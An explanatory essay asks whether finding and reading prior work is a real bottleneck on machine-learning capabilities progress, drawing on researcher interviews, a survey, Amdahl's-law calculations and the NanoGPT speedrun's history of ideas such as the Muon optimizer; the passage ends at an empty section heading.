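# Whether literature review is a real bottleneck on machine-learning capabilities progress

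## What would it mean for literature review to hold back machine-learning progress?

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer writes. Its best-known products now are large language models, which learn to predict text. "Capabilities progress" means improving what machine-learning systems can do or lowering the cost of getting them to do it.

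Literature review means finding, reading and comparing earlier work that bears on a research question. In machine learning, this includes code and reports of failure as well as papers. Literature synthesis is the part of literature review that combines many sources into one account of what is known. Language models can now do some of both, so it matters more than it used to whether doing them faster would speed up AI progress. The gain might be large, since more is published than anyone can read, but it might be close to nothing if researchers are held back instead by a lack of computing power or of time to get their code working.

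### One research cycle, and where earlier work enters it

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs. They described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. One round of that loop, or research cycle, consists of choosing an idea, implementing it, running the experiment and interpreting the result.

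Take a researcher who wants a better optimizer, which is the rule that updates a model's weights (the numbers the model learns). During training, a program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how wrong its predictions are (the loss) and works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little (the gradient). The optimizer turns the gradient into an actual change. The usual choice, AdamW, does it like this:

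new w = w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here w is a weight, m is a running average of its recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The researcher has to pick the learning rate η, which sets the step size, and the weight decay λ, which pulls weights towards zero. Such settings are called hyperparameters, and they cause most of the trouble in this example.

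A better optimizer brings the model to the same loss on less text, and so with less computing. This saving matters because pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, accounts for most of the training cost. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) puts pretraining at over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model.

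Earlier work first matters when a researcher chooses what to try. The optimizer AdamW treats each weight separately. Other optimizers, from Preconditioned SGD and Shampoo in 2018 to the more recent Soap and Muon, treat a layer's weights as a matrix and multiply the gradient by other matrices. Wen and colleagues tested AdamW against ten alternatives and found that the fastest were all matrix-based. A researcher who knows this can skip many less promising ideas.

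Then the researcher needs an implementation. Matrix methods do more arithmetic at each step, but earlier papers had shown that careful programming keeps the overhead under 10%. A researcher who wrote a slow version from scratch could easily conclude that the method isn't worth using. Wen and colleagues released their code and the logs of their runs, which saves other researchers days of work.

The comparison has to be fair, and the field has done badly at this. A series of papers claimed that new optimizers train models about twice as fast as AdamW, but several of them took their AdamW settings from the recipe OpenAI published for GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW itself trained a model with 100 million weights up to twice as fast. None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about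 1.1 times for the largest model in the study, which had 1.2 billion weights.

The warning had already appeared in two papers from 2021. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* examined LAMB, an optimizer whose inventors reported that it beat Adam at very large batch sizes. With careful tuning, Adam gave better results than the published LAMB figures in the same number of training steps. The second paper, which Wen and colleagues cite, found that unequal tuning could account for most of the speed-ups claimed for new optimizers. It's unclear whether later researchers missed these papers, or read them and lacked the computing power or patience to act on them. Better search would have helped only in the first case. Researchers also got the weak baseline from the literature, copying it from one paper to the next.

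Researchers also review the literature to check whether their ideas are new. Muon now has so many relatives that *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* sets out a common framework for them and derives several new ones from it. An academic with a "new" variant has to know whether it already exists. This check seems to matter less for capabilities progress than for a career, since a trick that works is useful even if it is unoriginal. A lab that duplicates earlier work loses what it spent on the experiments.

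Researchers need the literature again when they interpret their results. A second benchmarking study, published at about the same time, ranked an optimizer called Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues tentatively attributed most of the disagreement to batch size. The other team's most carefully tuned runs used batches of at most 0.1 million tokens (pieces of text), while theirs used at least 0.4 million. A researcher who had read only one of the two papers could pick the wrong optimizer for their hardware.

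### Where capabilities progress comes from

The main sources of capabilities progress are more computing power ("compute"), better algorithms (such as a better optimizer), and better data. More compute lets a developer train a larger model or train it for longer. A better algorithm gets more out of the same compute. Better data can mean more text, or more carefully cleaned and chosen text.

These sources depend on each other. In an essay for the OECD on the state of language models in early 2022, Byun and Stuhlmüller, two members of the research lab Ought, wrote that performance had risen smoothly with compute, the amount of data and the number of weights, as long as the other two were not in short supply. They also wrote that most of the improvement in language models had come from scaling these up, and little from new designs. The second claim is one sentence in an essay with a different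 focus, and it is four years old, so it is weak evidence. But if it is even roughly right, it limits what faster reading could do, because reading faster doesn't add compute.

Literature review can still matter for scaling, because research informs how labs spend compute. Developers commonly start from a rule of thumb, worked out in a 2022 paper, of about 20 tokens of training text for each weight. Wen and colleagues use this ratio as their unit of measurement. A lab that didn't know the rule could waste a good part of a very large budget. But it's plausible that most of this benefit comes from a handful of famous papers that everybody in the field has already read.

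### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People who call literature review a bottleneck may mean that it takes up much of a researcher's time. They may mean that speeding it up would raise the output of the whole research process. This is the ordinary engineering meaning, and it is what "bottleneck" means here when used alone. Or they may mean that researchers who skip it or do it badly make mistakes that waste a lot of work, such as repeating an experiment that has already failed elsewhere. These claims are easy to confuse, but any one of them can be true without the others.

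There is a standard formula for getting from time to output, Amdahl's law. If a step takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times faster. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies it to research in general. Suppose literature review and the forming of hypotheses together take 5% of a project. Making them 100 times faster then shortens the project by less than 5%. In the formula, p is 0.05 and s is 100, and the project runs about 1.05 times as fast. The 5% is his supposition and not a measurement, but the logic holds for any share that small.

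Literature review can take up a large share of a researcher's time without slowing the research. If a researcher reads for two days during a five-day training run, skipping the reading would not finish the project any sooner, because the reading is not on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long a project takes. In that case, applying Amdahl's law to hours worked overstates the gain from faster reading.

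The formula can also understate the gain, because it assumes that speeding up one step leaves the rest of the work unchanged. This failure seems to me more important here.

The formula can also understate the gain, because it assumes that speeding up one step leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a project takes ten research cycles of ten working days, each testing one idea and including half a day of reading. Reading takes 5% of the time, so making it instantaneous saves five days out of a hundred. Now suppose an existing report shows that two of the ten ideas don't work. Finding it before the project starts saves twenty days. The researcher could then double the reading time in the remaining eight cycles and still finish in 84 days.

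So skipping a step that takes little time can hold back progress a lot, yet making that step faster may not help. If the optimizer researchers knew that AdamW needed tuning and didn't tune it, a better search engine would only have told them what they already knew.

### Where the question came from

The dispute arose over Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. Ought, a small nonprofit lab, developed it, and Elicit has since become an independent public benefit corporation, according to Ought's website. The stated goal in Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022) was to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning", not to speed up machine learning. Such reasoning covers weighing evidence, designing research plans and evaluating interventions. Ought hoped that AI would become at least as useful for forecasting and policy, where feedback is slow or absent, as for tasks where success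 is easy to measure.

Ought started with literature review partly because it has well-documented procedures that a program can follow step by step. Another reason, according to Ought's spring 2022 progress report, *Elicit*, was that around 30% of the researchers who signed up had said they most needed help with literature review, by far the largest group. This suggests that literature review felt like a burden to people who were already looking for a research assistant. It is rather little evidence about machine learning, since Elicit then worked best on questions about the effect of one thing on another, like those in medicine, social science and economics.

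Ought planned for Elicit to do much more than find papers. It wanted Elicit to automate many kinds of research work by 2023 and, from 2025, to transform "any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions". Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, James Brady, Elicit's head of engineering, called literature review "only one small part" of the goal. The future uses he listed included brainstorming research directions and finding critiques.

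In April 2022 a reader worried about dangerous AI asked whether Ought's work might speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder, answered that he expected Elicit to reduce the overall risk even if it contributed something to capabilities. He argued that if Elicit were useful enough to matter for capabilities, it should be very useful for safety too. He also said he would be surprised if Elicit helped capabilities much compared with tools and organisations built for that purpose.

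In the comments on Ought's progress report, a user pointed out a weakness in the argument from equal usefulness. Much research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) appeared on web forums that Elicit didn't seem to search, and this user found the tool "far more useful for general ML/capabilities stuff". Stuhlmüller had already conceded that Ought wasn't yet supporting safety research very well and said it meant to do better. Still, the exchange was mostly about who would benefit more, and neither side estimated how much faster machine-learning research would go. Part of the worry was also that Elicit might become an assistant that plans research, which could speed up the field even if its search for papers made no difference.

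### The two views

On one view, machine learning advances through compute, experiments and engineering skill, much of it tacit, and faster reading adds little. Researchers' own accounts give this some support. The people Owen interviewed described planning as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as slow, though he notes that planning time is hard to separate from time spent studying other work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which also draws on interviews, summarizes the potential bottlenecks as compute for large experiments, the collection of real-world data and the time experiments take to run. It doesn't mention literature search there, but omission from a short summary is weak evidence. Blekhman comes closest to arguing for the view outright, but he is writing about science as a whole. For machine learning, people more often assume the view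 than argue for it. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a forum post about how far a shortage of compute slows research, complained that people who call compute the bottleneck had "just said vague things" and never committed themselves to a model.

On the other view, finding earlier results, techniques and failures shortens research, and the benefit grows as the literature does. Byun and Stuhlmüller are the clearest named proponents of this view. They write that search relies too heavily on guessing keywords, that it can take days to find the phrase another discipline uses for the same thing, and that many researchers have "horror stories" about finding the most important paper a year into a project. For machine learning, the strongest version of this view would add that reading about someone else's experiment can replace running one's own, which helps most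 when experiments are expensive. But Byun and Stuhlmüller are writing about research in general, and about a product they were building. Their most striking figure comes from the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who observed himself at work in 1957 and found that 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He studied only himself, and the 85% included calculating and plotting graphs, which computers took over long ago.

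## How much research time goes to finding and reading prior work?

Licklider kept a record of his own hours, but the evidence for machine-learning researchers is less precise. A few have described a typical working day to an interviewer, and others have answered a survey question about which parts of writing a paper take them longest. Neither source gives the share of time spent finding and reading prior work, though the interviews suggest that a very large share is unlikely.

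### What researchers say about their days

Owen (2024) gives the full account of his eight interviews in *Automation of AI R&D*. Each lasted about an hour, and he spent the first 10 to 20 minutes asking about the person's typical day and the main tasks in it. Three of the interviewees worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD.

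Seven of them brought up studying other work, which Owen uses to include reading papers, studying other people's code and going to talks. They typically meant a literature review near the start of a project, and described it as separate from coming up with hypotheses. One said they would begin anything new with "a short literature review" to check that the work hadn't already been done.

Owen doesn't say how short that time is, and the overlap between reading and planning makes it hard to infer. His participants were more specific about engineering, the slow part of their work. One estimated that debugging took up about 70% of their coding time, if debugging includes everything after the code first fails. The same person expected to need about five rounds of debugging to get a fairly complex training method working.

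Another answer puts a rough upper limit on one participant's reading time. They said an AI agent able to implement and run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. The other 40% includes planning, interpreting results and talking to colleagues as well as reading, so reading takes less than 40%, and probably much less. But the 60% isn't typical. A different participant thought the same agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", because their engineering work was harder and less well defined.

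It is also unclear what counts as literature review. The participant who gave the 60% figure had spent at least a month implementing and testing published variants of sparse attention, which saves computing by having a language model compare each piece of text with only some of the others. Finding and reading the papers was presumably a small part of that month, and the rest was coding and running experiments. If all of this counts as literature review because it compares earlier work, literature review's share of research time goes up a lot. But a better search engine would hardly have shortened that month, though a better coding agent might have.

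These interviews have limitations besides their sample size. Owen calls the time estimates approximate and speculative, and he proposes measuring researchers' time directly, for instance by recording their screens. He also set aside 20 to 40 minutes of the hour for two example engineering tasks, implementing sparse attention and fixing a bug in GPU code. Participants thus had more prompting to talk about code than about papers, although the open question about their day came first.

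The larger problem is that the interviews date from 2024, when people still typed most of their own code. One participant thought working with an AI assistant could improve their productivity by 20 to 50% at most, and called even that optimistic. If coding has become much faster since then, the old split between coding and reading time no longer holds.

### A survey about writing papers

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent survey as part of *GHOSTCITE*, a study of references to papers that don't exist. They received 97 responses and excluded three for contradictory answers. In one of the forty questions, respondents could pick up to two stages of writing a paper as the most time-consuming.

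Of the 94 people who remained, 62 picked conceptualization as one of their two slowest stages, and 36 picked writing the introduction. Literature search was picked by 24, or about a quarter, the same number as for "review" and for "technical description". Five picked formatting references. Xu and colleagues report a lower figure for literature search, 13.7%, because they divide by the 175 picks rather than by the number of people.

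Like Ought's sign-up figure for Elicit, the two percentages show that a fair number of people find this work burdensome, but not how many hours it takes. If literature search took everyone exactly a tenth of their working time, nobody might pick it or a great many people might, depending on how the other stages compared.

The survey's list of options left out coding and running experiments, so it compares literature search only with other kinds of thinking and writing. Literature search might well have received fewer picks if those two had been included. But respondents probably counted some of their reading under other options. People read to form ideas, which could count as conceptualization, and an introduction usually has to explain what others have done. "Literature search" also sounds more like finding papers than reading them.

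The respondents were not much like the staff of a leading AI lab. Students made up 64 of the 94, including 13 undergraduates, and 14 people had not yet published a peer-reviewed paper. Only 20 named machine learning as a research area. AI also received 20 picks, and many of the rest went to computer security. Xu and colleagues recruited through social media and by emailing 300 researchers from the committees and author lists of leading conferences. I expect newcomers to spend more of their time on the literature than people who have followed a topic for years. If so, the survey overstates the burden on experienced researchers.

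Keyword search was the most common way to find related work, picked by 68 respondents, while 62 followed citations from one paper to the next and 33 used AI tools such as ChatGPT. Of the 75 people who used AI for research, only six named academic search tools such as Elicit or Semantic Scholar. Any gain from faster literature review would therefore be on top of the AI help that some researchers already use.

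### The most that faster reading could save

Even without a measured share of time, Amdahl's law gives the gain from faster reading for any share we care to assume. Here p is literature review's share of the project and s is how many times faster it becomes:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

As s grows, p / s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p) but can't exceed it, however good the tool.

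Suppose that literature review takes 10% of a project, implementation takes 60%, and planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting results take 30%. These numbers are invented, though the 60% is in line with what one of Owen's participants said. Making literature review five times faster would shorten the project to 92% of its original length, a speed-up of 1.09 times. If literature review took no time, the speed-up would be 1.11 times.

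The first increases in reading speed bring most of the gain. Doubling reading speed makes the project 1.05 times as fast, which is about half the maximum possible gain. Going from five times faster to a hundred times faster adds about two percentage points. A tool that cuts an hour's search to ten minutes is therefore nearly as valuable to the project as one that cuts it to ten seconds, if both find the same papers.

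The share of time spent on literature review limits how much a faster reading tool can speed up a project. If review took 25% of a project, instant reading would make the project 1.33 times as fast. Instant reading would double the speed only if review took half of the project, and nothing in Owen's interviews suggests a share that high. The participant whose experiments took 60% of their time would work at most 1.67 times as fast, even if they spent the other 40% only on reading.

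A speed-up of 1.09 times would finish a year's work in about eleven months, and a lab would gladly pay for that. But it is small compared with the gains people have in mind when they worry, or hope, that AI will transform the pace of research. Judged only by hours saved, literature review looks worth speeding up, but not much of a bottleneck.

### What happens when coding speeds up

This conclusion assumes that the other 90% of the project stays the same, but implementation has been changing quickly. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb.

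All of these figures come from Anthropic itself. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* adds that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also notes that Anthropic admits counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, one Anthropic engineer had not written a line of code in five months.

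Merged code provides no evidence about literature review, because reading papers leaves no record in a codebase. It doesn't measure time spent coding either. If Claude writes 80% of the lines, coding doesn't necessarily take a fifth of the hours it used to, because engineers spend time instructing Claude and reviewing its output.

Another result in the paper is closer to literature work. Anthropic describes a test in which an AI system receives the materials behind a published paper and must rerun everything to see whether it gets the same results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored close to the maximum. This could save researchers time in checking earlier work. But the task is easier than the month of work on sparse attention, where the researcher had to implement the methods as well as run them.

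We don't know how much faster implementation has become, so the table below shows several possibilities. We use the same invented project, now 100 days long, and assume that only implementation speeds up.

| Speed of implementation | Days the project takes | Literature review's share of those days | Further speed-up if reading took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 10% | 1.11 times |
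| 2 times faster | 70 | 14% | 1.17 times |
| 10 times faster | 46 | 22% | 1.28 times |
| Instant | 40 | 25% | 1.33 times |

Literature review takes ten days in every row, so its share of the project grows only because the other work shrinks. When implementation is ten times faster, eliminating literature review makes the whole project 1.28 times as fast, a larger gain than at the original implementation speed. An eightfold gain in coding speed would put a lab near this row, but if lines of code overstate that gain, as Anthropic accepts, the lab belongs higher up the table.

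There are two reasons not to overstate this. First, planning, waiting and interpretation still take 30 of the 46 days, or 65%. Halving that time would make the project 1.48 times as fast, a bigger gain than eliminating literature review. Second, if engineers now have to direct and review the work of coding agents, that supervision takes up some of the time they save on typing.

The table also holds reading speed constant. This seems unlikely to be right, since the models that write code can also search for papers and summarize them. If reading became five times faster and implementation ten times faster, the project would take 38 days, and literature review would take two of them, about 5%. Removing those two days would make the project only 1.06 times as fast. Faster coding makes literature review a bottleneck only if literature review is harder to automate than coding.

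Literature review might be a real bottleneck on machine-learning capabilities progress. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) describe instructions that turn an ordinary coding agent into a research agent for mathematics and machine learning. The agent plans, writes code, runs experiments and keeps a report, and its longest session without human help lasted over 20 hours. It is also instructed to search the literature, but Zimmer and colleagues warn that it can't guarantee its ideas are new, and they leave it to the human researcher to know the related work thoroughly. They also found it especially useful to give the agent working code and a write-up of approaches already tried.

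In this system, the agent runs many of the experiments, while a person still does part of the literature review. The lower rows of the table show the same pattern. Zimmer and colleagues don't report how many hours either task takes. Some of the person's remaining work concerns originality, which matters more for publishing a result than for improving a model.

### Reading while a model trains

So far I have counted every day of reading as a day added to the project, but reading done during a training run doesn't delay the project. A screenshot from Zimmer and colleagues shows their agent more than eight hours into a session, with six training runs going at once and nothing to do until the next scheduled check. A researcher in that position would have plenty of time to read.

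Suppose that five of the ten days of literature review in the original 100-day project fall during training runs. If reading took no time, the project would finish five days sooner rather than ten, and the speed-up would be 1.05 times instead of 1.11. If all of the reading fell during training runs, the project wouldn't finish any sooner.

I doubt the correction is usually that large. Owen's participants typically reviewed the literature early in a project, before they had anything running. Researchers have to do the reading they need to choose a first experiment before they can run it. Reading to understand a surprising result may also delay work if the researcher needs the answer before choosing what to run next. General reading to keep up with the field fits most easily into waiting time.

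Researchers can also use the time they spend waiting for experiments. Someone with two projects can write code for one while a model trains for the other, so an hour saved on reading is an hour gained for other work, even if the project they were reading for finishes on the same day. The critical path determines how soon one project ends, but working hours matter more for how many projects a team can finish in a year. More projects also need more experimental compute. If the hardware is already in use around the clock, the extra hours may just produce a longer queue of experiments.

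### Reading that makes a cycle unnecessary

The other correction, for experiments that the right paper makes unnecessary, goes in the opposite direction and can be much larger. Let a be the share of research cycles that better reading makes unnecessary. If the cycles are all about the same length, the project now takes

(1 − a) × ((1 − p) + p / s)

of its original time. Go back to the case where literature review takes 10% of the project and becomes five times faster. If it also avoids 20% of the cycles, the project takes 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74, of the original time. The speed-up is 1.36 times, where faster reading by itself gave 1.09.

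Most of this speed-up comes from the avoided cycles. If reading took as long as before but still avoided 20% of cycles, the speed-up would be 1.25 times. Avoiding 10% of cycles would speed up this project as much as making all reading instantaneous.

The formula also gives a limit on how much extra reading is worthwhile. If careful reading avoids a fifth of the cycles, the researcher could spend up to three and a half times as long on the literature in each remaining cycle without lengthening the project. On these numbers, a researcher who skimps on reading to save time could easily finish later.

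Evidence on time use can therefore settle only part of the question. If researchers got a tool that let them read five times as fast, and used it to read five times as much, literature review would still take 10% of each cycle. Screen recordings would show no change in how they divide their time, but if the extra reading avoided a fifth of the cycles, the project would go 1.25 times as fast. Time-use data also can't distinguish a researcher who spends little time on the literature because they don't need it from one who is neglecting it and repeating other people's failures.

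More reading also doesn't always reduce the number of cycles. One of Owen's participants mentioned that papers nobody could reproduce were among the problems they had to sort out with colleagues. A researcher who finds such a paper sooner will also start pursuing its result sooner. If a tool makes reading five times faster but leads the team into enough dead ends to add 10% more cycles, the project takes 1% longer than it would have without the tool.

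Faster coding also reduces the number of days that finding prior work can save. Avoiding 20% of the cycles saves 20 days in the 100-day project, but only about nine when implementation is ten times faster and the project takes 46 days. The proportion is the same, but each cycle takes less of the researcher's time, so it becomes more tempting to try an idea than to look for someone who has already tried it. That is sensible when the experiment is small, but less sensible when each run ties up expensive hardware for days, because faster coding doesn't make the run cheaper.

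## Are advances in machine learning built from ideas already published?

Reading published work can spare a researcher an experiment that is bound to fail, or supply a working technique that the researcher would otherwise have to invent. If most advances in machine learning combine published techniques in new ways, then prior work matters for capabilities progress.

Faster search would not necessarily have brought those advances sooner. The people who made them may have known the relevant papers for years and been waiting for better software or a reason to try. Evidence that advances reuse published ideas is fairly plentiful, but there is much less evidence about whether slow search delayed them, and most of it comes from the histories of particular ideas.

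### A public race to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest, provides the most detailed public record of where improvements come from. Under the rules on its host page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27, on a geometric average. Contestants may change the model's design, the optimizer, the hyperparameters and the code, but not the stream of training text. Because results vary from run to run, they must repeat a run enough times to show that the average loss is 3.28 or lower.

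The race began in May 2024 with Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights. His reproduction took 45 minutes to train. By January 2025 contestants had cut the time to under three minutes, and by March 2026 it was 1.43 minutes.

Contestants in the speedrun publish the code behind each record, and the next contestant starts from that code. In that sense, every advance builds on published work that nobody has to search for.

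This model is much smaller than a commercial one. Jordan tried the October 2024 version of the code on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233 of computing instead of $576. He concedes that some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scale, and when Wen and colleagues compared optimizers, the advantages they found shrank as models grew.

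### Where the speed-ups came from

In an April 2026 note, *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems do research and engineering, classified the first 77 records. One researcher reviewed the code changes with help from an AI coding agent. The accompanying descriptions often cited a paper or a tweet as the source of the idea.

The classification has two parts. One is how deep an idea is. Shallow changes include tuning a hyperparameter or upgrading a software library. Moderate changes adapt something in a way that takes expertise. Deep changes are new ideas or unexpected borrowings from another area, and a breakthrough is new research that others adopt widely. The other part is where the idea came from:

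| Origin | Meaning | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Applied directly from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, a fast implementation of attention | 6.7 times |
| Adapted | Existing work, with significant changes | Skip connections in the pattern of an image network (the U-net) | 3.0 times |
| Invented | Core idea originated in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6 times |

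The product of these figures is about 32, which matches the overall speed-up of 31 times apart from rounding. Because the figures multiply, a fair division of the progress has to use logarithms, so that each doubling of speed counts the same. By that measure, imported ideas account for a little over half of the progress, adapted ideas for about a third and inventions for about a seventh.

The result is similar when the changes are grouped by depth. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper changes contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. One of the largest single gains came when a contestant moved the code to FlexAttention, a newly released part of the PyTorch library, which cut training time from 7.2 minutes to about 5. FlexAttention is sophisticated software, but METR describes the contestant's contribution as essentially a migration.

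The speedrun was mostly reuse, but the share of inventions rose sharply over time. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with about a third of the next 57. Muon made training 1.26 times faster, and the later inventions together made it about 1.27 times faster again. Training sped up about 2.1 times in total over those later records, so inventions account for roughly a third of the later progress on a log scale.

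The early pattern arose because the race started from a copy of a 2019 model, which lacked years of published improvements. A leading lab's code already contains most of those improvements, so the later records are probably a better guide to its work. Two thirds of those later records still came from imported or adapted ideas.

The division between published and invented ideas is also uncertain, because an idea counts as invented if nobody spots a precedent, and people may have missed one in a literature this large. The data also include only ideas that worked. Some improvements had little to do with ideas, old or new. For example, one record came partly from the discovery that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

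### What contestants did with their time

The dates of the early records are relevant to whether search was slow. Contestants set the second record on 6 June 2024 and the third on 4 October, then ten more in about seven weeks. One of those ten, set on 14 October, combined several techniques already in use elsewhere and cut the time from 22.3 minutes to 15.2.

Most of those techniques could presumably have been added in June, and the delay seems to have been mainly because few people had taken up the contest yet. But the October record also had a new contributor, who may have known things Jordan didn't. A good literature tool might have given Jordan the same list of techniques four months earlier.

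For its July report, *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) interviewed two contestants about the later records. The two had set 25 records between them. They estimated that six of these, which together made training 9.8% faster, took 142 hours in total.

Three of the six clearly drew on outside papers. They took 61 hours and yielded improvements totaling 3.6%, or about 17 hours for each 1%. The other three took 81 hours and yielded 6.2%, or about 13 hours for each 1%. In this very small sample, starting from a paper gave the contestant no advantage. The comparison leaves out the hours that went into those papers.

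Two of the three borrowed ideas required almost no reading. One was a straightforward port of a published method, and almost all of the two days spent on it went into tuning. The other was a one-line change that also needed a lot of tuning. The third required heavy reading because its contributor was writing a blog post about batch size and went through practically every relevant paper on Muon. That project took 40 hours, including experiments.

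If half of those 40 hours went on reading, which is a guess, reading would make up about 14% of the 142 hours, plus a little more for the other records. If reading had taken no time, the six records would have arrived about 1.16 times as fast, which is close to the gain from instant reading in the previous section's hypothetical project.

METR also asked a language model to estimate the effort behind each record from the code and the discussion around it, and these estimates favour borrowing far more strongly. Imported changes took an estimated two hours or so of work for each 1% of speed-up, and invented changes about eight times as much.

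However, the eightfold difference is weak evidence. METR told the model that inventions need more exploration than imports, so the difference is partly built into the estimate. Many of the imports also date from the early months, when speedups were easy to find. METR calls the effort estimates very speculative, and they agreed poorly with the contestants' own figures for the same six records.

One of the two contestants tries to keep up with the papers. The other, who has more records (18), rarely reads any and looks for odd patterns in the model's weights or in the text it predicts. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". That doesn't necessarily mean searching the literature would help, because the contestant with more records deliberately gets most of his ideas elsewhere.

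*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a record-setter's account of the 2025 contest, argues that reading a paper, applying it and moving on to the next leaves a person drawing inspiration from the same places as everyone else. It also argues that on a heavily optimized task, the remaining gains are things nobody has thought of. The record-setter found one by studying how the model predicted an unusual web address perfectly the second time it saw it, which led him to widen the span of text that some layers could use after training.

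This argument applies best where the obvious ideas from the literature have already been adopted. It is also one successful contestant's view of his own methods. Several of the changes he lists did come from papers, including a way of extending the model's context and a better calculation inside Muon.

### How Muon came about

Muon is the most influential idea to come out of the speedrun. METR calls it a breakthrough, and Chinese developers later used it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR classifies it as an invention, but most of its parts are old.

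Muon is one of the matrix-based optimizers described earlier. It starts from a running average of a layer's gradients, a matrix G. Any matrix can be written as

G = U S Vᵀ

where U and V describe directions and S holds a list of positive numbers, the singular values, that measure how strongly G acts along each direction. In a typical gradient a few directions dominate. Muon discards S and updates the weights along U Vᵀ, so that every direction counts about equally.

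The standard way to find U and V is much too slow to repeat at every training step. Muon avoids it with a method called a Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales G down to a matrix X and then applies the following rule five times:

new X = 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (X Xᵀ) X + 2.0315 (X Xᵀ)² X

The rule leaves U and V alone and changes only the singular values. A value of 0.1 goes to 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. It never settles at exactly 1 but soon stays between about 0.7 and 1.1, which Jordan found is close enough. The rule consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very fast. In the speedrun it added less than 2% to the training time.

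Günther Schulz published the underlying iteration in 1933. Shampoo, the optimizer that Muon most resembles, dates from 2018. In 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed that a simplified Shampoo amounts to the U Vᵀ update, and they suggested computing what Shampoo needs with a Newton–Schulz iteration. Jordan credits them for this step. In an earlier image-recognition contest, his group had worked out the other details by experiment, including the order of the operations, the three constants and the use of 16-bit numbers instead of the 32 or 64 bits that versions of Shampoo often used.

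The people who built Muon knew the earlier work, and Bernstein, who wrote the crucial part, sent them a draft before publishing it. He shares the credit for the first Muon record, set on 4 October 2024, within about five weeks of the paper's appearance. A search tool could not have found the unpublished draft, and it could have saved very little time once the paper was out.

The longer delay is harder to judge. Schulz's iteration and Shampoo both existed by 2018, so someone could have combined them six years earlier. A search would have helped only a person who already suspected that a numerical method from 1933 belonged in an optimizer. A tool that proposed such links unprompted might have saved years, but it would have to do much more than speed up search. Muon also needed a lot of trial and error that used little compute, which the speedruns provided.

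Later improvements to Muon spread quickly as well. The paper *The Polar Express* gave a more accurate version of the iteration in May 2025, and contestants were using it within about five months. It cut roughly one second from a 140-second run.

### Two other borrowed ideas

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and faster ways of computing it helped the speedrun several times. Flash Attention 3 saved about three seconds in 2025. The delay in using it came from a compatibility problem rather than from finding it. The speedrun uses a PyTorch tool to compile its training code for speed, and contestants had to use a version of Flash Attention 3 that worked with this tool but that its maintainers hadn't yet merged into the main release.

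Something similar happened with a known weakness of attention, its lack of a built-in way to do nothing. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* mentions many published remedies. The author had found these, but most either didn't fit Flash Attention 3 or slowed training too much, so he wrote one that used less compute.

The better case for search is the bigram hash embedding, a record from late in the contest. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has about 2.5 billion possible bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring tokens, too many for each to have its own entry in a table. Hashing assigns the pairs to a much smaller number of shared entries. The model looks up the entry for each pair and adds it to its calculations at every layer.

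According to METR, this record combined a 2017 idea about hash embeddings with ideas from Engram, a design by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The 2017 idea was available before the race began, so the gain might have arrived a year or more sooner if someone had come across it in 2024. But Engram may have made the old idea look worth trying, and a search result from 2017 is easy to ignore when nobody has shown that the idea helps.

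Better search could plausibly have helped with at most one of these three, and perhaps shortened the long gap before Muon. But histories like these are biased towards the sceptic's view, because they cover only ideas that somebody found. A useful paper that everyone has overlooked does not appear in a list of records.

### Experts who read before they started

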